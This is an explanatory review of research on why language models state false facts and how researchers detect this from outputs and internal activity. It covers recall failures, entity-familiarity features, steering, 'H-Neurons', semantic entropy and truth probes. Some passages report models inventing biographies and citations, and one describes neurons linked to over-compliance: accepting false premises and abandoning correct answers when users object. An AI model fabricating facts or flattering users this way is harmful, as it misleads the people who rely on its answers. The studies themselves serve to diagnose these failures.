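The number of errors in larger models that count as retrieval failures depends on how researchers decide that a model has stored a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in Wikipedia. The test for a known fact is harder, because the model must answer four questions about it, two in each direction, and get each one right more than half the time.

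By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Larger models stored more facts but weren't necessarily better at recalling them.

The definitions explain part of the gap, since storage requires only one success and recall requires four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would still fail the recall test for 34% of facts. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training. Many more facts may be missing among those that appear once on an obscure web page.

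In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take questions that a model has answered wrongly and ask them again with different wordings, instructions and settings for choosing tokens, without adding information. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", though they know that it was Noah's ark.

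When no version produces the correct answer, the error is a *confabulation* if the model never expresses doubt. If the model expresses doubt at least once, the case counts as *expressed uncertainty* and not as a hallucination. This definition of confabulation is narrower than the use of the word for all false statements.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions. They labelled the errors twice, the second time with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

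| Type of error | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of these two models' errors, then, were on questions they could sometimes answer correctly. But for the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly only 17% of the time across 30 wordings, and Llama 13%.

Some of those successes may be luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of 30 independent attempts would succeed at least once 79% of the time. Failing to get the right answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing, since another wording of the question might work. Other researchers look for such hidden knowledge in a model's internal activity.

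The categories predict which errors are easy to correct. Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations, which fits the idea that the model lacked those facts or could not retrieve them.

The researchers selected the questions, so the shares don't estimate how often each error occurs in ordinary use. A model also receives the label for expressed uncertainty if it expresses doubt in just one variation of a question, even if it confidently states a falsehood in reply to the original. The fall in confabulations from 36% to 4% shows that one added sentence could get a model to express doubt on most of the questions it had otherwise only answered wrongly. It doesn't show that the models usually declined when they lacked an answer.

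## Internal features that influence whether a model answers or declines

A model that fails to retrieve a fact can decline to answer instead of stating a false one. Researchers have found features inside several models that affect this choice. Many of these features respond to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can recall a particular fact about the person.

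### A default towards declining

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name was unknown to the model, so this was a guess. When a user asked the same question in a chat, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces what happened inside the model when it declined to answer.

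Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feedforward layers. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature raised or lowered the others and the output. The result is an *attribution graph*, a map of influences from the prompt to the next token. Because the graph describes the substitute rather than the model itself, they changed the same features in the real model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

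In the graph for the Batkin question, features related to sport made the names of sports more likely. A group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and made an apology more likely. These features get input from others that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens them further, and a general feature for first names helps activate that group. The model apparently treats a name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

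When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

A toy formula shows how such a circuit could behave:

$$c = \max(0,\; b - w\,r)$$

Here $c$ is the activity of the "can't answer" features, $b$ is their default input, $r$ is how strongly the model recognises the name, and $w$ is how strongly recognition inhibits those features. Suppose that $b$ is 4, $w$ is 1, and the model declines whenever $c$ is above 2 (these numbers are invented). For Batkin, $r$ is 0, so $c$ is 4 and the model declines. For Jordan, $r$ is 10, so $c$ is 0 and the model answers. For a half-familiar name, $r$ might be 3, so $c$ is 1 and the model also answers. The formula does not take into account whether the model can recall the requested fact.

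### Familiar names with missing facts

Lindsey and colleagues found a real case of this kind. When they asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

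Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Activating these features in the Batson question made the model invent an answer, and inhibiting them strongly enough in the Karpathy question made it decline. It seems that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default of declining, and then had to produce some title.

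The same thing could happen with the invented botanist Elsa Norrby. A few mentions of her work on mosses might make her name familiar enough for the model to start a biography, even if it had never stored her birthplace. The first sentences would be true, but the model would then complete "She was born in" using only the general pattern for Swedish botanists.

Interventions on the sports questions mostly supported the circuit as well. Switching on the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the successful interventions also needed feature activity far above the levels on the original prompts,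 which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also leave open whether the circuit reflects some deeper information the model has about what it can recall, or just a plausible guess based on how familiar the name is.

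Features for declining can also respond to things other than whether the model knows the answer. In an example on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, a model told to act as a preschool student avoided a question about the square root of 27 and suggested playing with blocks instead. The model answered correctly without that instruction, but acting as a child had boosted an "I don't know" feature.

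### Finding features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models with a more systematic search. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them, such as a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. Some labels must be wrong, since a model can get a fact right by chance or fail to recall one it has stored.

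The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, the tools that Suresh and colleagues applied to shuffled text, to break down the model's activity at the last token of each name. For each feature, they compared the share of unknown names that activated it with the share of known names that did:

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

A feature that was active for 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. To find a general feature, the researchers calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name feature for the misspelled "Michael Joordan".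 The same two features distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows the share of titles that activated each feature.

| Model | Feature for unknown names | Feature for known names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
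| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The models are very unlikely to have stored facts about these songs, although some titles may match older ones. The features respond in the expected direction in all three models, but in both Gemma models the feature for unknown names missed almost half of the titles. The signal is therefore often absent, which may partly explain why models don't decline more often.

### What steering does

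To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues *steered* the model, which means adding a feature's direction to its internal activity while it processes a prompt:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers at one position, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. They applied this at the last token of the name and the tokens that close the user's request.

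Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "unknown" made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering it towards "known" only slightly reduced how often it declined, but in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and steering Llama towards "known" didn't reduce how often it declined at all.

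The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model. At a strength of 200, it replied that it didn't have access to such information. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a meaningless word fragment.

Steering towards "unknown" also made the attention heads that extract facts attend less to the name. This would disrupt the recall pathway described in the previous section, so the feature may both make a fact harder to retrieve and make the model more likely to decline. In Gemma 2 9B, though, the top feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

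Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on base models, yet steering with them changed how often the chat models declined. Google had included examples in Gemma's post-training that encouraged it to decline rather than guess. The natural explanation is that pretraining had already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, since familiarity helps a model predict text, and post-training then connected that signal to declining. Preventing every part of the chat model from writing to the "unknown" direction made the model decline much less often, which supports this account.

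### Whether models use these features normally

The most effective strengths were about twice the size of the model's own activity at those layers. An intervention that large could affect the output through routes that ordinary activity never uses. Che and Li tested this with the same two features in Gemma 2 2B (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, 2026).

They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown names, strong steering raised the share the model declined from 33% to 79%. They then set the "unknown" feature near the top of its ordinary range, at the name's last token only. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting the feature far above its ordinary range raised the share by 12 points, still much less than the 46 points from the original steering, which also changed the later tokens.

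In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown names and copied a feature's value from one question to the other. If the feature controls the decision, a known name with an unknown name's value should make the model decline about as often as the unknown name does. The share of the effect that copying transfers is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{change in declining after copying the value}}{\text{natural difference in declining}}$$

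They also copied values the opposite way to see how much of the natural difference disappeared. Besides the two single features, they tested a whole direction in each model, calculated as the difference between its average activity for unknown and known names.

| What they copied | From unknown to known names | From known to unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, "known" feature | 5% | 20% |
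| Gemma, whole direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, whole direction | 89% | 7% |

Gemma declined questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often than questions about known names, so the 12% in the first row is only about 3 points. None of the four results for single features differs reliably from zero. The whole directions had larger effects, but the pattern differed between the models. In Llama, adding an unknown name's value is nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing that value has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value has a larger effect than adding it.

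The single features did no better in a test of factual accuracy. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used something's common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare one, such as BFP4F. Copying all of the activity at the name's last token from the common version to the rare one closed nearly all of this gap, while copying only the "known" feature closed none of it.

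So information about familiarity seems to influence whether these models decline, but it is spread over much more of the network than one feature. The same doubt applies to the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the interventions also needed unusually high strengths. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat those experiments because the model's weights aren't public.

### Recognition without declining

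Newer and somewhat larger models show similar effects. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering Gemma-4-12B along a direction for familiarity could make it decline every question about well-known athletes or answer every question about unknown and invented ones. Without steering, it declined to discuss only a few well-known athletes, mostly those with the lowest familiarity scores. Steering along a second direction, in later layers, also controlled whether the model declined, but didn't change familiarity. Recognising a name and declining a question therefore appear to be separate steps, as in the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, though steering alone again can't show that the model normally connects them this way.

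A model can also distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones without declining to answer about the unfamiliar ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that Bielik models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes even though their internal activity separated invented names from famous ones almost perfectly. In 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, including 42 who don't exist, the models declined twice and hedged once. The signal distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names, so it gave similar scores to invented athletes and to real but obscure ones. It also appeared at smaller model sizes than knowledge of the facts did. A small model may therefore recognise many names but recall very little about them, which is the situation that produced the false answer about Karpathy.

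This difference between models also shows up in their answers. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying fame. Some models often declined when the name was obscure, and the rest always wrote a confident biography. Differences in post-training are a likely cause, since even the small Bielik models had the signal needed to decline.

### Neurons that predict false answers

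The features above respond to names before the model answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked instead for individual neurons in the feedforward layers that are more active while a model writes a false answer. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without declining. This excluded answers that were wrong only because of random sampling.

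For each neuron $j$, they measured its share of the layer's output at the words containing the answer:

$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the layer's whole output, $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$, and the bars denote the length of each list. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions. A penalty in the training pushed most neurons' weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which the researchers call *H-Neurons*, made up less than 0.1% of the total in every model.

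The table shows how often the classifier correctly labelled new answers as true or false. Each test set had equal numbers of true and false answers. For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last two columns show results for questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
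|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

On trivia, classifiers using H-Neurons were 70% to 84% accurate, against 56% to 68% for those using random neurons. They also did better on biomedical questions, although they had been trained only on trivia. The clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the classifier did worse than chance. High scores on these questions are also easier to reach than they look, because the right response to a question about a non-existent medicine is to point out the problem, and a classifier can succeed by distinguishing such a response from an ordinary answer.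 That may be why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when a user objected, and go along with requests they should have refused. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. This would fit with the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since a model that is more inclined to comply should decline less often.

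The link is suggestive, but the changes weren't always steady, and some models became less compliant at certain strengths. One of the four tests is also a poor measure of over-compliance, because it asks a model questions about a text containing false information, and answers that follow the text count as correct in the original test. Gao and colleagues write that simply turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to control false statements while keeping a model useful.

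The same classifiers worked on the base models, and post-training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. The signal seems to come from pretraining, as with Ferrando and colleagues' features.

### The re-examination of H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They could again detect false answers from a few neurons, but found little reason to think those particular neurons were special.

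Cavus and colleagues report larger detection gaps than the original ones on trivia and biomedical questions, but they measure the gap differently. The original gap is the accuracy with H-Neurons minus the accuracy with random neurons, which for Gemma-3-4B on trivia is 76.9 − 62.0 = 14.9 points. Cavus and colleagues use *AUROC*, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, so their result of 0.811 is a gap of 0.311. Their gap would be larger even if both classifiers were equally good, because random neurons already do better than guessing.

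Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true answers and on false ones, is a fairer comparison. On trivia, it was 71.2% in the new study and 76.9% in the original. When Cavus and colleagues applied their trivia classifier to other questions, as Gao and colleagues had done, it reached 78.1% on biomedical questions (71.0% in the original) and 65.3% on questions people typed into Google (70.7% in the original). The new study therefore replicated the detection result, but its classifier wasn't clearly better than the original.

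The main problem is the choice of neurons. Of the 22 that the method selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that it left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and tiny differences in the data can decide which. With almost 350,000 neurons to choose from, many ordinary neurons may also be this closely correlated with another, so the correlations alone don't show that the selection is unreliable. But when the researchers resampled the training data and ran the search again, two selections typically shared only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

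Switching off the H-Neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the H-Neurons. The reported significance test compares switching off the H-Neurons with no intervention, so it doesn't show that their effect differs from that of random neurons.

The drop in accuracy counts against the idea that these neurons produce false statements, since switching off a cause of errors should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. But the model may have declined to answer more often. The study's grading rules count an explicit refusal as incorrect, so accuracy could have fallen even if the model made fewer false statements. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the intervention damaged the model's other abilities.

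Other work suggests that the neurons depend on the kind of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers in five small models on six kinds of question in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of question they were trained on, but only 0.563 on the others. However, the six kinds included moral judgements, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code. A wrong answer to these is more a mistake of judgement than a false memory, so it's not surprising that the signals differ. The classifiers transferred better between Cavus and colleagues' three sets of factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

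### Separate signals within one reference

Most of these studies treat an answer as entirely true or false. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of a single reference, which often mixes true and false details. When they asked Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, for 15 references on a computer science topic, it got the title right in 40% of them, the year in 41% and the authors in only 13%.

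Researchers trained a separate classifier for each part of a reference, using the model's activity at the words of that part. Each classifier detected errors in its own part well, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but performed close to chance on the other parts (0.46 to 0.59). For example, the classifier for author names could not reliably detect errors in titles. This may be partly because a classifier can learn which sorts of names tend to be wrong, which doesn't help with titles, since they are ordinary phrases.

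Chen and colleagues then selected neurons for each part, using a method better suited to correlated neurons than the one Gao and colleagues used. Amplifying these neurons increased errors and suppressing them reduced errors, though the size of the effect varied between parts. Switching off random neurons brought no such improvement. If these results hold up, a general decision to answer or decline can't be the only thing that determines whether a reference is true, because that decision comes before the model writes the authors' names, which can still be wrong after a correct title.

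## Whether a model's internal state separates its false statements from its true ones

Some false statements are guesses, such as when a model picks one of many Swedish towns as Elsa Norrby's birthplace. Others look more like recall, as when a strong association makes a model name Toronto as the capital of Canada every time. Measuring a model's uncertainty should detect the guesses but may miss the errors that come from strong associations.

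### Comparing the meanings of several answers

A simple way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. But some answers, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", mean the same thing despite their different wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

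The method samples ten answers to a question. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The probability $P(c)$ of a meaning $c$ is the total probability of the answers in its group, and the *semantic entropy* is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

If a developer doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, the share of the ten answers in each group can stand in for $P(c)$. The table applies this version to three invented sets of answers.

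| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Elsa Norrby born? | 4 Stockholm, 2 Gothenburg, 2 Uppsala, 1 Lund, 1 Växjö | 1.47 |
| Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? | 10 Charles Darwin | 0 |
| What is the capital of Canada? | 10 Toronto | 0 |

The first row comes from

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 2 \times 0.2\ln 0.2 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.47$$

Ten answers get the maximum score, 2.30, when each has a different meaning. If the method compared wordings instead of meanings, ten differently worded answers about Darwin would also score 2.30. The last row shows the method's main limitation, which is that a consistent error gets the same score as a consistently correct answer.

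Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording of answers.

The method is designed to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the G12C form of a protein and sometimes named the G12D form. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones that the method isn't designed to catch, so a score of 0.790 suggests that arbitrary errors were common in these models. The method can also give a false alarm when answers differ only in detail. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in two others, the method put the answers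 in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### From asking the model to reading its activity

Sampling many answers is slow. An earlier, more direct method was to ask a model whether the answer it had just given was true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on models with up to 52 billion weights. The probability a model assigned to "True" helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This worked better in larger models, and better still when the prompt also showed other answers the model had produced.

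Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained this way on trivia could partly predict its success at mathematics and code, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. The predictions depended at least partly on the model itself, not only on how hard a question is for any model. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

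A year later, Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to label statements as true or false. They trained it on statements about five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth. When it read the best layer of Llama 2-7B, the probe labeled 83% of statements correctly on average.

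Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced this result almost exactly but objected that many of the false statements were implausible. Azaria and Mitchell had made them by swapping in random terms, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". When Servedio and colleagues used false statements that Llama itself rated as plausible, the probe's accuracy at the same layer was 74%, or 77% if it had also trained on such statements. On Llama's own answers to trivia questions, its accuracy was only 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

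That last test was unusually hard because it included only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of its attempts. A probe that measures how uncertain the model is about a question can't tell right answers from wrong ones on this test, because both come from the same questions. The same probe could do considerably better in ordinary use, where some questions are much easier for a model than others. The low score therefore suggests that probes get much of their accuracy from detecting the difficulty of the question rather than the truth of the answer.

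Servedio and colleagues may also have probed the wrong token. They followed Azaria and Mitchell in using the last one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For trivia answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer. The position made little difference for Llama 3 8B Instruct (0.81 and 0.83).

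Orgad and colleagues then tested whether a probe trained on one kind of task could detect errors in another. Across ten sets of questions, most probes did better than guessing on tasks they weren't trained on. But they rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output for the answer tokens, which requires no training. The probes that did were mostly trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. These models therefore don't seem to have one general signal for truth that a probe could learn from any task.

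*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of true and false statements and concluded that the signals depend on superficial resemblance to text the model has seen. A probe's score can also reflect accidental differences between the true and false examples in a test. *PARALLAX* (2026) warns that such differences are pervasive in popular test sets, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a probe has found anything about truth.

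### Correct answers that a model ranks first but doesn't write

Some experiments suggest that a model's activity can favour the correct answer even when its output doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this *hidden knowledge* and define it by ranking. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to some method of scoring answers, is

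$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activity gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so $K$, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 5/8, and a probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

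However, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. It ranked both above the wrong answers but, with the usual cut-off of 50%, would have labelled all six answers false. Hidden knowledge in this sense means that the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which doesn't necessarily make its scores usable as a warning that an answer is false.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output. The gap depended heavily on the model, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list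 by hand.

The probe helped less in practice, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% when it chose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the list had always included the true answer. Even then, the probe wouldn't have ranked the right answer first for most questions, so the facts were either missing from the model or present in a form the probe couldn't detect.

Orgad and colleagues had earlier used a probe to choose among 30 answers from Mistral. The gains were largest, sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points, on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Large gains are less surprising on these questions because they were selected for the model's failure to favor the right answer, so another way of choosing could correct many answers and spoil few. The probe's success still shows that the model's internal activity contained information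 that its usual choice didn't reflect.

### Errors that resemble recall

The hardest errors to detect should be those that a model produces in the same way as its correct answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this. A model may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct, and wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" as well. Both answers draw on the same association between Obama and Chicago.

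They collected two models' answers to the same 12,293 prompts and blocked attention to the subject's name, much as Geva and colleagues had done. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. The table shows the AUROC of various detectors in distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

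| What the detector used | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

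Every detector worked well on the unassociated errors and badly on the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Their rule for sorting the errors exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the errors it classes as associated already resemble correct answers in one respect. The score of 0.69 on associated errors is still better than guessing, so the detectors find a weak signal there.

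Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but 29% of its errors about the most popular subjects. Detectors are therefore likely to do worst on well-known people and places, where readers may be least inclined to check. Orgad and colleagues found a similar divide when they trained probes to recognise types of error. The probes were much better at identifying questions to which a model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90) than questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

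A model can even confidently misstate a fact that it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, began with questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then added a short introduction before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these cases, depending on the model and the measure of certainty (semantic entropy was one), the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

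Mistral-7B-Instruct's confident errors recurred on the same trivia questions more often than chance would predict. With two different introductions, the sets of questions with confident errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random selections of errors. Post-training also seemed to make the errors more confident. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors after the child's request had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 90%.

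The introductions may have caused some of the errors, which would make those errors weak evidence about ordinary use. One introduction described two students taking a hard test, with Alice the smarter of the two and Bob answering the questions. A model that continues this text may be predicting what a mediocre student would write. The experiment shows that a model's answer can be false even when its uncertainty is low, but it doesn't measure how often people meet such errors.

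Kim and colleagues tested detectors on what they call confabulations, errors that persist through every rewording without any expression of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense. When the models could say "I don't know", few confabulations remained, and seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these on average, though the detectors varied widely. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the models had already expressed doubt, where a warning is least needed. Among the methods that measure uncertainty, those that read internal activity detected confabulations best.

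### Finding the false claim in a long text

Most of these tests used short answers, but a biography can contain a dozen true claims and one false one. To find the false one, a detector has to distinguish between claims about the same person. A signal that only reflects how obscure the person is can't do this, because it is the same for every claim.

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to the problem by splitting each text into claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times without seeing the text, and the method calculates the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. If Norrby's biography says she was born in Uppsala and the new answers are Stockholm, Lund and Stockholm, the entropy is 1.04. If the text also says she grew up speaking Swedish and every new answer agrees,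 the entropy for that claim is zero.

This method was tested on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. It detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The sample is small, but the biographies resemble the texts in which people encounter false claims.

Results from internal activity are less encouraging. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested ways to identify individual false tokens in text by Llama-2-7B-chat. A detector that used 33 features measured from outside the model had an AUROC of 0.747. Probes of the model's internal activity scored lower, whether they used the best single layer or all 32 layers. Related methods reach about 0.87 when they judge whole responses, possibly because they mostly detect difficult questions.

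The paper's conclusion that a model does not "know" it is hallucinating is too strong. A probe can fail because it is too simple or has too few examples, and this comparison used a small set of texts from one old model. Chen and colleagues' specialised classifiers did detect errors in the separate parts of a reference, so a model's internal activity can reveal false details within a text in at least one narrow setting.

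The model that wrote a text may not be the best one to examine. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for false passages by using the internal activity of a different model as it reads the text. If that works as well as using the writing model's own activity, successful detection is weak evidence that the writing model had any special information about its errors. The reading model may have stored the correct fact or learned what invented details tend to look like.

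### Whether models are indifferent to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that these errors should be called "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than "hallucination". In this sense, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that a language model's purpose is to produce text that looks like human writing, and that its output is therefore bullshit even when accurate.

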